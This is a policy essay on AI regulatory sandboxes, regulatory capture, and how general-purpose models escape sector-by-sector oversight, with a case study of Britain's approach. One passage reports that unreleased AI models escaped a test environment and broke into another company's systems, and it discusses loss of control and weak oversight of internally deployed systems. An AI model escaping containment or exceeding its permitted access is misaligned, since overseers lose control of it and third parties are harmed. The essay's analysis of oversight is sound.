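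Covenance also had to pay to run the model during the tests, which limited how many the team could do. This is a serious problem because finding rare harms takes tens of thousands of uses, so small firms will produce the weakest evidence about them. Buscemi and colleagues write that EUSAiR "would" refer the point to the AI Office, which might then change how sandboxes work, but both steps are hypothetical.

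They acknowledge that the two cases show only that MARLA can describe what happened in a project. Finding out whether it improves anything would take a controlled comparison, which they didn't attempt. They also acknowledge that a company may revise its tests within days or weeks, while a European standard takes years, so a system may have changed substantially before anyone adopts the lessons from testing it. EUSAiR's sandbox method also leaves out general-purpose models themselves, because the EU supervises those centrally.

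Better evidence would have to start with a record of what the regulator believed before each trial. The Datasphere Initiative places evaluation in the last of five phases of running an AI sandbox, which is too late to record those beliefs. After the trial, an evaluator could check which beliefs had changed, whether any guidance changed too, how long this took, and whether other authorities used the result. Comparing these findings with what the same regulator learned from an advice office would also test Allen's claim.

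Little of this evidence is likely to come from the EU's national sandboxes soon, because governments now have until August 2027 to set them up. Researchers could study Norway's sandbox sooner, because its exit reports are public, and so are many of the laws and official guidance that came after them. They could list what Datatilsynet concluded in each of the 16 projects and look for those conclusions in later rules.

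## Do sandboxes lead to regulatory capture?

Officials who run a sandbox learn mostly from the firms inside it, and critics fear that these officials come to see new products as the firms do. Little direct evidence so far shows that a sandbox has turned a regulator against the public interest. The best-documented case, Canada's oversight of crypto trading platforms, looks more like delay and limited understanding than capture. Large AI companies have stronger ways to influence policy than joining a sandbox. Governments that tell regulators to promote growth may also get lenient regulation without any pressure from industry.

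### Money, outlook and jobs

The oldest explanation of capture is material interest. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that state power is a potential resource or threat to every industry, as *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* recounts. A company that already has a licence may welcome strict licensing because it keeps competitors out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

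The theory of regulatory capture does not fit sandboxes well. Most sandboxes aim to help new firms enter a market, which established firms have reason to oppose, and a start-up short of cash has little to offer an official. The theory fits better when a sandbox admits large companies, or when a waiver spares a few firms costs that their competitors still have to pay.

Officials can also adopt an industry's outlook without expecting to gain anything. James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied how finance was regulated before the 2008 crisis, called this cultural capture. He thought regulators were more easily persuaded by people they saw as part of their own group, knew socially or looked up to. Allen argues that a regulator who gets information mainly from companies, and seldom from independent researchers or consumer groups, will probably come to share the companies' views. Complex technology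 makes this more likely because officials have to trust explanations they can't check.

Some of that outlook may come from the sandbox idea itself, so an official could hold it before meeting any applicants. Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy pointed out in a 2022 piece for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law that the idea, as it developed in finance, assumes that innovation is nearly always good and that customers will weed out bad products.

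The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the companies it oversees. Officials who hope for a job at one of these companies may treat it more leniently years before they move, and those who have left government can lobby former colleagues. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a stake in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. Sandbox staff could be attractive recruits because they know both the rules and the technology, but nobody appears to have tracked where they work after leaving.

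### When a regulator becomes a promoter

In a sandbox, unlike in ordinary supervision, the regulator has a reason to want the firm to succeed. It has picked the firm out of many applicants, spent months helping it, and will look foolish if the firm fails. Allen argues that the regulator is then partly responsible for the firm's success and may become its "cheerleader", a term she takes from the law professor Deirdre Ahern. She also expects such a regulator to share less information. If another authority is running a trial with a rival firm, each may withhold its findings to help its own firm. Allen compares this to the years before 2008, when financial regulators failed to discuss risks that cut across their responsibilities.

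The cases in finance and health give her first claim mixed support. Utah's AI office has continued its prescription trial against the wishes of the state's medical board, much as a promoter would. But Norway's data protection authority told NAV, a participant in its sandbox, that NAV's project lacked a legal basis, and the MHRA published figures showing that a participant's note-taking tool often went beyond its intended purpose. Neither authority had waived a rule for its participant, so bad news would have harmed them less than it would harm Utah's office.

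Allen's second claim has less support, because she gives no example of a sandbox regulator withholding results from another regulator to protect a firm. In Norway, some lessons went unused, but there was no sign that officials were protecting a firm. Other authorities are equally uninformed whether a regulator hides a finding or forgets to pass it on, but forgetting is much easier to fix.

### What would prove capture

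People often allege capture when regulation fails. Carpenter and Moss, Harvard professors who edited a book on preventing capture, recall that after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a columnist called the agency overseeing offshore drilling a "rubber stamp for BP". They thought such charges might be right but wanted better proof.

Under their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, regulation must move away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy departed from it, and connect the departure to something companies did. A lax rule isn't enough to show capture, because the regulator may have lacked knowledge or staff, or the legislature may have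 wanted the rule to be lax.

The public interest is the hardest part of regulatory capture to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging it by the laws that elected politicians have passed, so that a regulator is captured when it serves industry at the expense of a law's intended purpose. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong.

By this standard, the FCA isn't captured just because it helps start-ups, since it has a statutory duty to promote competition. Even keeping a waiver in place while customers lost money would count as capture only if the firm had pressed for it. We can't tell from the British funding studies whether this has happened.

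### Canada's crypto platforms

Canada has a longer record. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines how its securities regulators oversaw platforms where people buy, sell and store crypto-assets. It uses the legal powers the regulators relied on, the terms they set for individual platforms and their public statements. It covers the period from the collapse of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX in 2019 to the beginning of 2025.

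Customers leave money and crypto-assets with a crypto platform, so its managers can steal or lose them. Canadian securities law had prohibitions broad enough to cover much of what the platforms did, so the platforms had a reason to seek entry to the sandbox. Provincial regulators then used their ordinary power to exempt a firm from particular rules and impose conditions in return. In August 2020, Ontario's regulator allowed Wealthsimple to run the first regulated platform under the scheme, according to Investment Executive.

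The special terms lasted longer than the sandbox. Wealthsimple received new decisions in 2021 and 2023, and a later decision, the Ontario Securities Commission's *Wealthsimple Investments Inc*, still describes the platform as operating "on an interim basis". When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were working under individual waivers. The terms sometimes differed between platforms, and the regulators gave no public reason. The regulators also did not always enforce the waivers as written. In 2023 and 2024 they tolerated stablecoin trading on the platforms, although they had publicly suggested that the terms prohibited it.

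Sarro credits the regulators with reducing the greatest danger to customers, which was that a platform would steal their assets or fail to safeguard them. The regulators were slower to address risks that ordinary securities don't have, and tended to act only after the public had been harmed.

Allen quotes Sarro's cautious inference that the Canadian record lends "at least some weight" to the worry that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. If securities law exists to protect investors, years of unexplained differences in their protection depart from its purpose. But Sarro's published summary contains no evidence that platforms lobbied for those differences or for the delay in writing general rules, so it doesn't show that the departure resulted from industry's intent and action, as capture requires.

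Some of the regulators' behaviour also points away from capture. After several large platforms failed in 2022, the regulators demanded stricter undertakings and told unregistered platforms to accept them or stop operating in Canada, as the law firm Dentons told its clients. In August 2024 the regulators ordered platforms to register with the investment industry's self-regulatory body, according to *Evolving crypto regulatory landscape* (Exner, 2025). That December, Ontario's regulator published a review of whether six platforms were complying with their individual terms (summarised in Mondaq's *Best practices from the Ontario Securities Commission crypto asset trading platforms*).

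Lack of capacity explains the pattern of risks better than capture does. Rules on safeguarding customers' assets are expensive for platforms, so a captured regulator should have been lenient about them. Instead, the regulators were strictest about this risk, which they understood from decades of supervising stockbrokers, and slow to address risks that stockbroking doesn't have. Caution may explain the repeated waivers, because a general rule would have committed the regulators to one view of a changing market. The stablecoin episode is harder to explain, since it might have been a concession to the platforms or an attempt to avoid forcing customers to sell in a hurry. Early drafts of the waivers and records of meetings would help to settle this.

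Even without capture, the outcome suited the platforms because they could stay in business for years on privately negotiated terms, while the public had little chance to debate what the general rule should be.

### How AI companies influence policy

Developers of general-purpose models have many ways to reach officials without joining a sandbox. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for such a developer. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research came up in ten. The paper also cites a count showing that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

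Most interviewees nevertheless did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Nobody described regulators identifying with AI companies, as Kwak had described in finance. The interviewees feared weak regulation or none, whereas Stigler's theory predicts strict rules that shut out new competitors. These were the opinions of a small group at a time when there was very little AI regulation to capture.

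Three interviewees said companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models, and one described efforts to move duties from developers to deployers. A government that relies on its sector regulators is therefore giving at least some developers what they asked for. Industry may influence the decision about who regulates before any regulator gets involved. Relying on sector regulators doesn't show capture, though, since governments have other reasons to use regulators they already have.

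Newer studies rely on counts rather than opinions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies swamp officials with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Businesses cited websites far more often than research or law. Their trade associations cited more legal and government sources than the companies did, which suggests that the two divide the work.

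Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. But citations are a limited measure of capture, because a developer's biggest advantage is unpublished knowledge of its own model, which it can share in a comment or a private meeting without citing anything. Research cited from a university also may not be independent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies directly shape the evidence base, because they do much of the research and have close ties to academics who do the rest.

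In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 capture mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. These included ten high-profile revolving-door cases, six American and three British. In four of the ten, officials held a stake in a company while in office.

The total of 249 is little evidence of how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure its extent. Their list includes exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws, which may be harmful but don't by themselves change how a regulator behaves. The results also depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection that researchers had put together, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits. Before discussing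 their differences, each article's two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The revolving-door cases are the most useful because others can check a job move or a shareholding.

### A duty to promote growth

Legislators can require a regulator to consider industry's success. The British government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation. Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* explains that regulators would have to give growth more weight in their decisions without undermining core objectives such as safety. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" on how to do this, and regulators would have to report on what they had done to support growth. A 2025 data law already gives the Information Commissioner's Office duties concerning innovation and growth, which members of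 the House of Lords worried would weaken the Office's protection of individuals.

Such a duty complicates the test for capture. If statutes define the public interest, a regulator that relaxes a rule to help AI companies grow may simply be obeying Parliament. Before the duty existed, the same decision might have looked like evidence of capture. Researchers would then have to ask whether companies brought about the duty itself, and study ministers and legislators instead of the regulator.

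The proposed duty isn't in force yet, so nobody has measured how it changes decisions. The reporting requirement is probably a bigger risk than the general instruction to consider growth. A regulator can count the companies it helped and the money they raised, but it can't easily count the injuries that a refused product would have caused. Staff who have to report the companies helped and money raised every year will have an incentive to increase those figures. The threat behind the duty adds to the pressure. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, recalled a suggestion in the government's AI action plan that a regulator too averse to risk might lose functions to a bolder body.

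Supporters can reply that regulators are already biased toward caution. Officials are blamed when a product they allowed hurts someone, but rarely when a useful product never appears. A growth duty could correct that bias, but it makes more sense for a regulator deciding how quickly to answer letters than for one deciding whether a medical chatbot is safe. Sarro's alternative avoids setting growth against protection. A sandbox could test new ways of achieving the existing aims of regulation, and a trial would succeed only if customers ended up at least as well protected.

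### Are many regulators harder to capture?

Supporters of oversight by sector also argue that it makes capture harder, because an AI company would have to win over the regulators of finance, medicine, communications and data protection separately, rather than a single AI agency. That agency would also deal mostly with one industry. Moss and Carpenter observe that industry-specific regulators became much less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation, and they doubt the old view that powerful firms inevitably capture their regulators.

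Having more regulators helps if industry must capture all of them to get its way, but not if capturing one is enough. Suppose there are ten regulators and industry has a 20% chance of capturing each, independently of the others. The chance that it captures all ten is about one in ten million, but the chance that it captures at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

How much a company gains from capturing one regulator depends on how many approvals it needs. A company whose diagnostic tool needs approval from both a medical regulator and a data protection authority gains little from capturing one of them. A company that can choose among sandboxes needs only the most lenient one, and can then show its certificate to investors and customers everywhere. Responsible AI UK's *Response to the DSIT’s Call for Evidence on the AI Growth Lab* (2026), which collects the views of a British research network,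 calls this "regulatory forum shopping". It also points out that when several institutions do the same job, one can step in if another fails, though they may duplicate work or compete in unhelpful ways.

The regulators' chances of being captured aren't really independent. Ten regulators under the same growth duty get guidance from the same ministers, and all of them may rely on the same few developers to explain how a model works. A small regulator with two engineers probably depends on that explanation more than a large agency would.

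Sector regulators are at least as likely to defer too much to the industry they oversee as to AI developers. This could sometimes work against developers. For example, banks would like someone else to pay when a model gives customers bad advice, so a financial regulator close to the banks might be eager to hold the developer responsible. But most sector regulators have no authority over developers, so developers have little reason to capture them.

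### Which safeguards would help

Published entry criteria make it harder for a regulator to admit a favoured firm. Responsible AI UK cites a warning by the researchers Kwok and Taeihagh that lenient entry requirements and weak oversight let private firms exploit sandboxes. The FCA publishes its criteria, but words like "genuine innovation" leave a lot to judgement, so it would help if it also published anonymised reasons for refusals. Entry criteria don't stop a regulator from becoming attached to a firm after admitting it.

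Publishing results deals with that problem more directly, as long as regulators publish the failures too. But in the Canadian case, regulators posted decisions about individual platforms, including the Canadian Securities Administrators' *In the Matter of Shakepay Inc* (2025), and outsiders who read the terms still could not learn why they differed from one platform to another. A regulator should have to explain each difference and report how customers fared under it.

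Seats for consumer representatives could counter the effect of regulators hearing only from firms. Responsible AI UK recommends panels of affected people and a statutory oversight committee that includes independent experts. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied suggest that civil society groups would bring plenty of evidence. Still, a consumer representative who meets the regulator four times a year would have much less influence than a firm that talks to its case officer every week. Representatives would need pay, technical help, access to the trial data and the power to make the regulator answer their objections in public.

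Regulators also need engineers of their own, as Wei and colleagues recommend. Engineers hired from AI companies bring the industry's outlook along with their knowledge. One former congressional aide told Wei and colleagues that technical staff sometimes make the strictest forms of regulation less likely, which could reflect industry influence or better judgement. Limits on engineers' shareholdings and on their moving straight to companies they have supervised would reduce the conflict of interest, but few engineers will apply if the limits are too strict.

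Of these safeguards, only independent evaluation could detect capture after it has happened. Regulators often hire their own evaluators, as Norway's data protection authority did. These evaluators can be frank, but they usually ask whether participants were satisfied and what the regulator learned. An evaluator looking for capture would compare the regulator's inspections, fines and handling of complaints for former participants with those for similar firms that did not take part. The evaluator would also need records of the meetings in which firms asked for changes to their terms, and funding from someone other than the regulator.

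A firm expiry date would address the problem Sarro found. A waiver could lapse after two years unless the regulator proposed a general rule, consulted the public and explained what the trial had shown. Sarro asks when the law should require regulators to replace individual waivers with general rules, and an expiry date would set that deadline in advance. Britain's bill would instead allow a relaxed rule to become permanent law quickly if its trial succeeds. That would prevent years of interim waivers, but Responsible AI UK objects that a successful pilot shouldn't be a reason to bypass normal democratic checks, especially if the public had no say in what counted as success.

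## Why does general-purpose AI fall between sector regulators?

Published results and expiry dates can keep a regulator honest about the firms it supervises, but most developers of general-purpose models aren't among them. Sector regulators miss risks from these models for five reasons: their powers apply to particular activities or purposes, deployers can't see inside the models they buy, one fault can affect many firms at once, some dangers belong to no industry, and AI agents can cross several industries in one task. A regulator that knows banking or medicine well can judge how a firm uses a model, but that knowledge helps much less when many sectors share a fault or when no firm in its sector is involved.

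### Pension advice without an adviser

In Britain, a company needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, such as giving investment advice, as a business. The technology doesn't matter, so a bank that advises customers through a chatbot faces the same tests as one that employs human advisers. But the developer of a general-purpose model hasn't set out to carry on any particular activity. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board, warns that general-purpose tools can shape people's financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity.

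Suppose a woman of 58 tells a general chatbot her salary, her debts and the size of her two pensions, and asks whether to merge them. A human adviser would need authorisation to answer and would have to make sure the advice suited her. The chatbot may give an equally personal recommendation without being authorised or checking that it suits her. If the recommendation is wrong, general consumer law might help her, but the formal routes to compensation for bad financial advice won't apply. Mills reports that about 26% of British adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, while only about 9% use traditional advice.

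The line also limits what regulated firms can offer. Under a scheme called targeted support, they can recommend something designed for a group of similar customers, but a recommendation based on one person's circumstances counts as full advice. Firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering the personal help that unregulated chatbots already give. This gives customers who want a quick personal answer a reason to choose the tool with the fewest protections.

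Medical device rules have a similar weakness when a developer says its chatbot has no medical purpose. A government could deal with the pension case by spelling out when a chatbot's answers count as financial advice. It would then have to do the same separately for medicine, law and tax, though the developer may not have planned for its chatbot to be used in any of these fields.

### A refusal the lender can't explain

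When a regulated firm deploys a model, its regulator can at least hold the firm responsible, but the firm may know little about the model. Suppose a lender buys software that reads applicants' bank statements and scores them, and the software company built it on a large developer's model. The lender rejects a woman because of a low score, and the software lists irregular income as the main reason. If the model mistook a transfer between her own accounts for a missing salary payment, neither the lender nor the software company may be able to tell.

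*AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines such chains. A company at the end of the chain can't probe a supplier's model as it would its own, so it has to rely on the supplier's explanation, making its own explanation less reliable.

Some deployers don't deal with the developer at all. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of business ties between AI companies. In one report, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service. Deployers are also often smaller and less technically capable than developers (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026), yet they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs.

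A deployer can still test the output, block risky requests, have a person review every refusal, or change supplier. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) advises financial firms to review their contracts with AI suppliers and to keep monitoring after launch, since a check at launch won't detect later deterioration. A large bank might negotiate advance notice of updates, but a small lender probably has to accept standard terms, and neither can retrain the model. If the regulator fines the lender, it may choose its next model more carefully, but other deployers will still be using the faulty one.

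### When many firms buy the same model

Financial firms told Mills that they depend on a core group of American models and a few large cloud companies. A breakdown or security breach at one supplier could therefore hit many firms at once. Mills also worries that firms with similar models could all start to treat the same customers badly, which would be harder to notice.

For example, an updated model might begin to rate self-employed applicants as riskier than they are. A self-employed customer can go elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but if ten lenders use it, all ten turn her down. A supervisor who visits them one at a time finds that each seems to be following its own lending policy. Mills concludes that such risks aren't visible "firm by firm".

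The data on how many firms share a supplier are still rough. Cen and colleagues searched for news about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Among 1,204 companies with ties that involved AI models, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 85% of the ties. These are counts of reported relationships, not of sales or users. The search started from large developers, so it was bound to find many ties to them. It also could not find private deals.

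Buying models from different developers may help less than firms expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accurate models from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes. A hospital that uses one leading model to check another therefore gets less protection than it might think.

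Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ of them, or 0.3%, would have got no interviews. When each employer ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews.

Random ranking is a generous standard, however, because human recruiters would also agree to reject somebody who lacked the skills for the job. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions researchers choose. Some questions are hard for everybody. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that using a single algorithm for all decisions of one type is less of a problem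 than critics suppose, and doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

I worry more about the difficulty of detecting mistakes than about the possible unfairness. A supervisor can find a lender's mistake by comparing it with other lenders, but not if they all make the same mistake. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, but somebody first has to notice the fault and trace it to the model.

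### Sixteen regulators and one fault

Suppose 16 sector regulators each receive an average of four complaints a month about wrong answers from AI tools. A developer then updates a model that firms in all 16 sectors use, and the new version raises each regulator's average to five.

We can judge whether anyone would notice if we assume that complaints arrive independently at a steady, known rate and that all the regulators count the same kind of complaint. The monthly totals then follow a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, which measures how far totals usually stray from the average, is the square root of the average.

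For one regulator:

1 extra complaint ÷ √4 = 0.5 standard deviations

For all 16 together, with an average of 64 complaints:

16 extra complaints ÷ √64 = 2 standard deviations

A single regulator gets five or more complaints in about 37% of ordinary months, so one extra complaint is hard to distinguish from chance variation. A pooled total of 80 or more across all 16 regulators would occur by chance in only about 3% of months. When *k* regulators all see the same rise, pooling their complaints makes the rise √*k* times as large relative to the noise, or four times as large with 16 regulators.

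A regulator counting only the complaints it receives would need 16 months to reach two standard deviations, and the developer might have replaced the model several times by then. The pooled total would reach about 3.5 standard deviations in three months.

A television report about AI mistakes could prompt people to complain to every regulator at once, although no model had changed. If such waves doubled the standard deviation of the pooled total to 16, the same rise would be only one standard deviation. Checking many models also produces false alarms. If an office tracked 100 models separately and investigated every rise large enough that chance alone would produce it in only 3% of months, it would open about three needless inquiries a month. A rise of two standard deviations is therefore a reason to look for a common cause, but it does not prove that there is one.

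Pooling complaints from all 16 regulators can also hide a fault. If only four of them oversee firms that use the faulty model, the fault adds four complaints to 64, which is again an increase of half a standard deviation. Pooling complaints from only those four would double the increase to one standard deviation. The investigators therefore need to know which model, and ideally which version, each complaint involves.

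Even a developer that has all the complaints in one place can struggle to detect a fault. In early March 2026, Anthropic began to investigate reports that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems. The company traced the problems to three separate changes that had affected different users at different times, and it fixed the last one on 20 April. The faults were in Anthropic's own products and did not affect the service through which other companies use its models, so the case does not show how a fault spreads through client firms.

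### Who collects the reports?

Regulators can't rely on automated monitoring alone to detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. The paper also points out that the signs of an incident are spread across developers, cloud companies and deployers, and that nobody sees them all. Researchers haven't settled whether harm from one model in many products counts as one incident or many.

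The EU's reporting rules probably wouldn't cover the complaints in the example. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A customer's loss of £50 because a bank's chatbot gave her the wrong penalty wouldn't qualify. Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems go to national authorities, while developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Two reports about the same fault could therefore reach different bodies, which would have to share them to see the connection.

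*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends mandatory reports in a standard form, with details of the system and how it was deployed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for collecting reports from both developers and the people and firms that use their models, and mentions the portal where America's road safety agency gathers reports of vehicle defects. Unlike a driver, who knows the make of her car, a bank's customer seldom knows which model wrote the answer she got. The bank would have to add that information, and it has little reason to unless a rule requires it.

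### Dangers outside every sector

If somebody uses a general chatbot to get help making a biological weapon, criminal law applies to that person, but no bank, clinic or phone company is involved whose licence a regulator could threaten to revoke. A medicines regulator employs people who understand biology, but its powers cover medicines and medical devices. The developer is best placed to make the model refuse such requests.

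A large cyberattack can have victims in every sector. A financial regulator can make banks strengthen their defences, and an energy regulator can do the same for power companies, but neither can require an AI developer to stop its model from helping the attackers.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways that people can't stop or correct. This could begin inside the company that built the system, before the system has any customers. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected. Two months later, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, OpenAI board member Paul Christiano warned that the company's current course would leave the danger of a catastrophic loss of control too high.

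Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why systems used only inside a company are particularly hard to oversee. Developers often give their staff versions that lack the safeguards in the public ones. They may also let these systems change the company's code or start training runs for new models. When a product is on sale, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Internal systems don't get this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

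Some newer laws apply to developers directly. California requires them to summarize the risks from internal use of their models every quarter, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The incident reports usually go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't regulate any industry. But the law doesn't define how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before some duties apply, and nobody independently checks the summaries.

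EU law is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use. A model that writes the developer's code every day while engineers continue to train it could fit either description.

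### One errand, three regulators

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user. In Mills's example, a person asks an agent to find a train from London to Cardiff that evening and book a standard fare. The agent checks her diary, works out whether she can get to Paddington station in time, and pays using permissions she has already granted.

Suppose the agent misreads the diary and buys a non-refundable ticket for a train she can't catch. The data protection authority can ask whether the agent had permission to read the diary, and it did. The rail regulator finds that the train company sold a valid ticket. The payment was within the limits she had set, so the financial regulator may see no fault either. The mistake happened when the agent combined the diary with the timetable, a step that none of the three supervises. She lost only the price of a ticket, but a similar mistake could do far more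 damage if an agent misread a hospital letter and cancelled her health insurance.

Existing payment rules assume that a person approves each payment, and Mills expects responsibility to become harder to assign as people delegate more. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies that run agents may not see the harm, because they monitor their own systems and the effects occur elsewhere. It proposes tools that would let agents report incidents, with filters to keep out large numbers of worthless reports. An agent's record could help an investigator follow the whole errand, but the agent won't report a mistake it hasn't detected, such as misreading a diary.

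### The case for regulating uses

The best argument for relying on sector regulators is that most harm from AI occurs when somebody uses it, and that the risk depends largely on the setting. A wrong drug dose that would be harmless in a novel is dangerous if it appears in a patient's record. The developer can't foresee every setting, and strict rules for the model itself would burden novelists as much as hospitals. Sector regulators know which mistakes are dangerous in their field and already have powers over the firms that could make them.

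Earlier trials support this. The hospital staff who relied too heavily on AI in the FAMOS test did so partly because they were tired, and the privacy problems with Copilot at the Norwegian university came from the contents of the university's emails. Mills worries about chatbots but concludes that regulating by activity "remains broadly sound". Regulating deployers can also influence developers. If regulators punish banks for bad automated advice, banks will pay more for reliable models, which will give developers a reason to supply them.

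This argument largely resolves the concern that deployers can't see inside a model. A lender doesn't need the training data to discover that its software rejects too many self-employed people, because it can compare rejected applicants with similar borrowers whose repayment records it has. It needs the developer's help to find the cause, but it can stop using the software in the meantime. Pressure through customers is weaker when the deployer is small or the developer earns most of its money elsewhere.

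If the risk depends on where an AI tool is used, a chatbot that recommends what to do with a pension should face the rules on pension advice, whatever its developer says it is for. Governments can extend those rules without creating a new regulator. For AI agents, governments could make the provider responsible for the whole task, although regulators would still need to agree on who investigates.

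Knowledge of a sector is much less useful against a fault in a model that several sectors use, because no regulator can tell from its own cases that other sectors have the same problem. Regulators can find out without merging, but they need a common form for reports, the name of the model on each one, and somebody to count the reports across sectors.

When someone uses a model to build a biological weapon, or when only the developer's staff use the model, there is usually no regulated deployer to put pressure on. Sector regulators can limit the damage from a cyberattack by making the firms they oversee harder to break into, but they can't reduce the help attackers get from the model. In these cases, a regulator would need power over the developer.

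## How has Britain's reliance on existing regulators worked?

Since 2023, successive British governments have left AI to each industry's existing regulators, without passing a general AI law or creating an AI regulator. The results are best documented in finance. Financial authorities have warned banks about AI-driven attacks, planned a stress test and begun to oversee nine suppliers directly. But they have no general authority over how a developer trains or releases a model, and politicians disagree about whether a British law could give anyone that authority.

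### Five principles and no new powers

In March 2023 DSIT, the government's technology department, set out the policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The paper listed five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and get it put right. Each regulator would work out what the principles meant in its own field. For example, the FCA would decide what fairness required of a lender, and the MHRA would decide what safety required of a diagnostic tool.

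The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to them after a trial period, but never did. Regulators could therefore apply the principles only within their existing powers, and most regulators' powers did not cover the developers of general-purpose models.

DSIT also planned a central team to monitor AI, look for risks that cut across sectors, and help regulators coordinate. The team might connect complaints from several sectors about the same faulty model, but it would have no power over the developer either.

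The government acknowledged part of this problem in February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation. It accepted that highly capable general-purpose systems were a challenge for regulating AI by the context in which it is used, because deployers may be poorly placed to deal with risks that come from the model. It said binding duties on developers might eventually be necessary.

### What the regulators did with the principles

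Ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024, and about a dozen did. Most explained how existing law covered AI. The FCA pointed to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm. The Bank of England had issued principles in 2023 for how banks should manage the risks of all models, including AI. The MHRA's plans included the AI Airlock.

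Relying on existing regulators was a sensible start, because a bank doesn't need a new rule to know that its chatbot mustn't mislead customers. The approach was less helpful to executives who wanted to know how much testing was enough.

Four of the regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. In April 2024 it opened a pilot advice service for innovators whose questions concerned at least two of its members. A company building a financial chatbot could ask about data protection and financial rules together. But the forum has no legal powers, and it can't advise on medical device rules because the MHRA isn't a member. The advice service, which companies use voluntarily, also provides no system for collecting reports of a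 model's faults.

Figures on staff and money are patchy. In 2024 Ofcom counted about 60 AI experts on its staff, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in every industry, said its total budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016. The government offered £10 million to improve AI skills and tools across all regulators, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called clearly insufficient. Regulators count AI staff differently, so nobody can combine the published figures into a national total. The figures do suggest that the policy depends most on the few regulators that can afford engineers.

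### A committee of MPs examines finance

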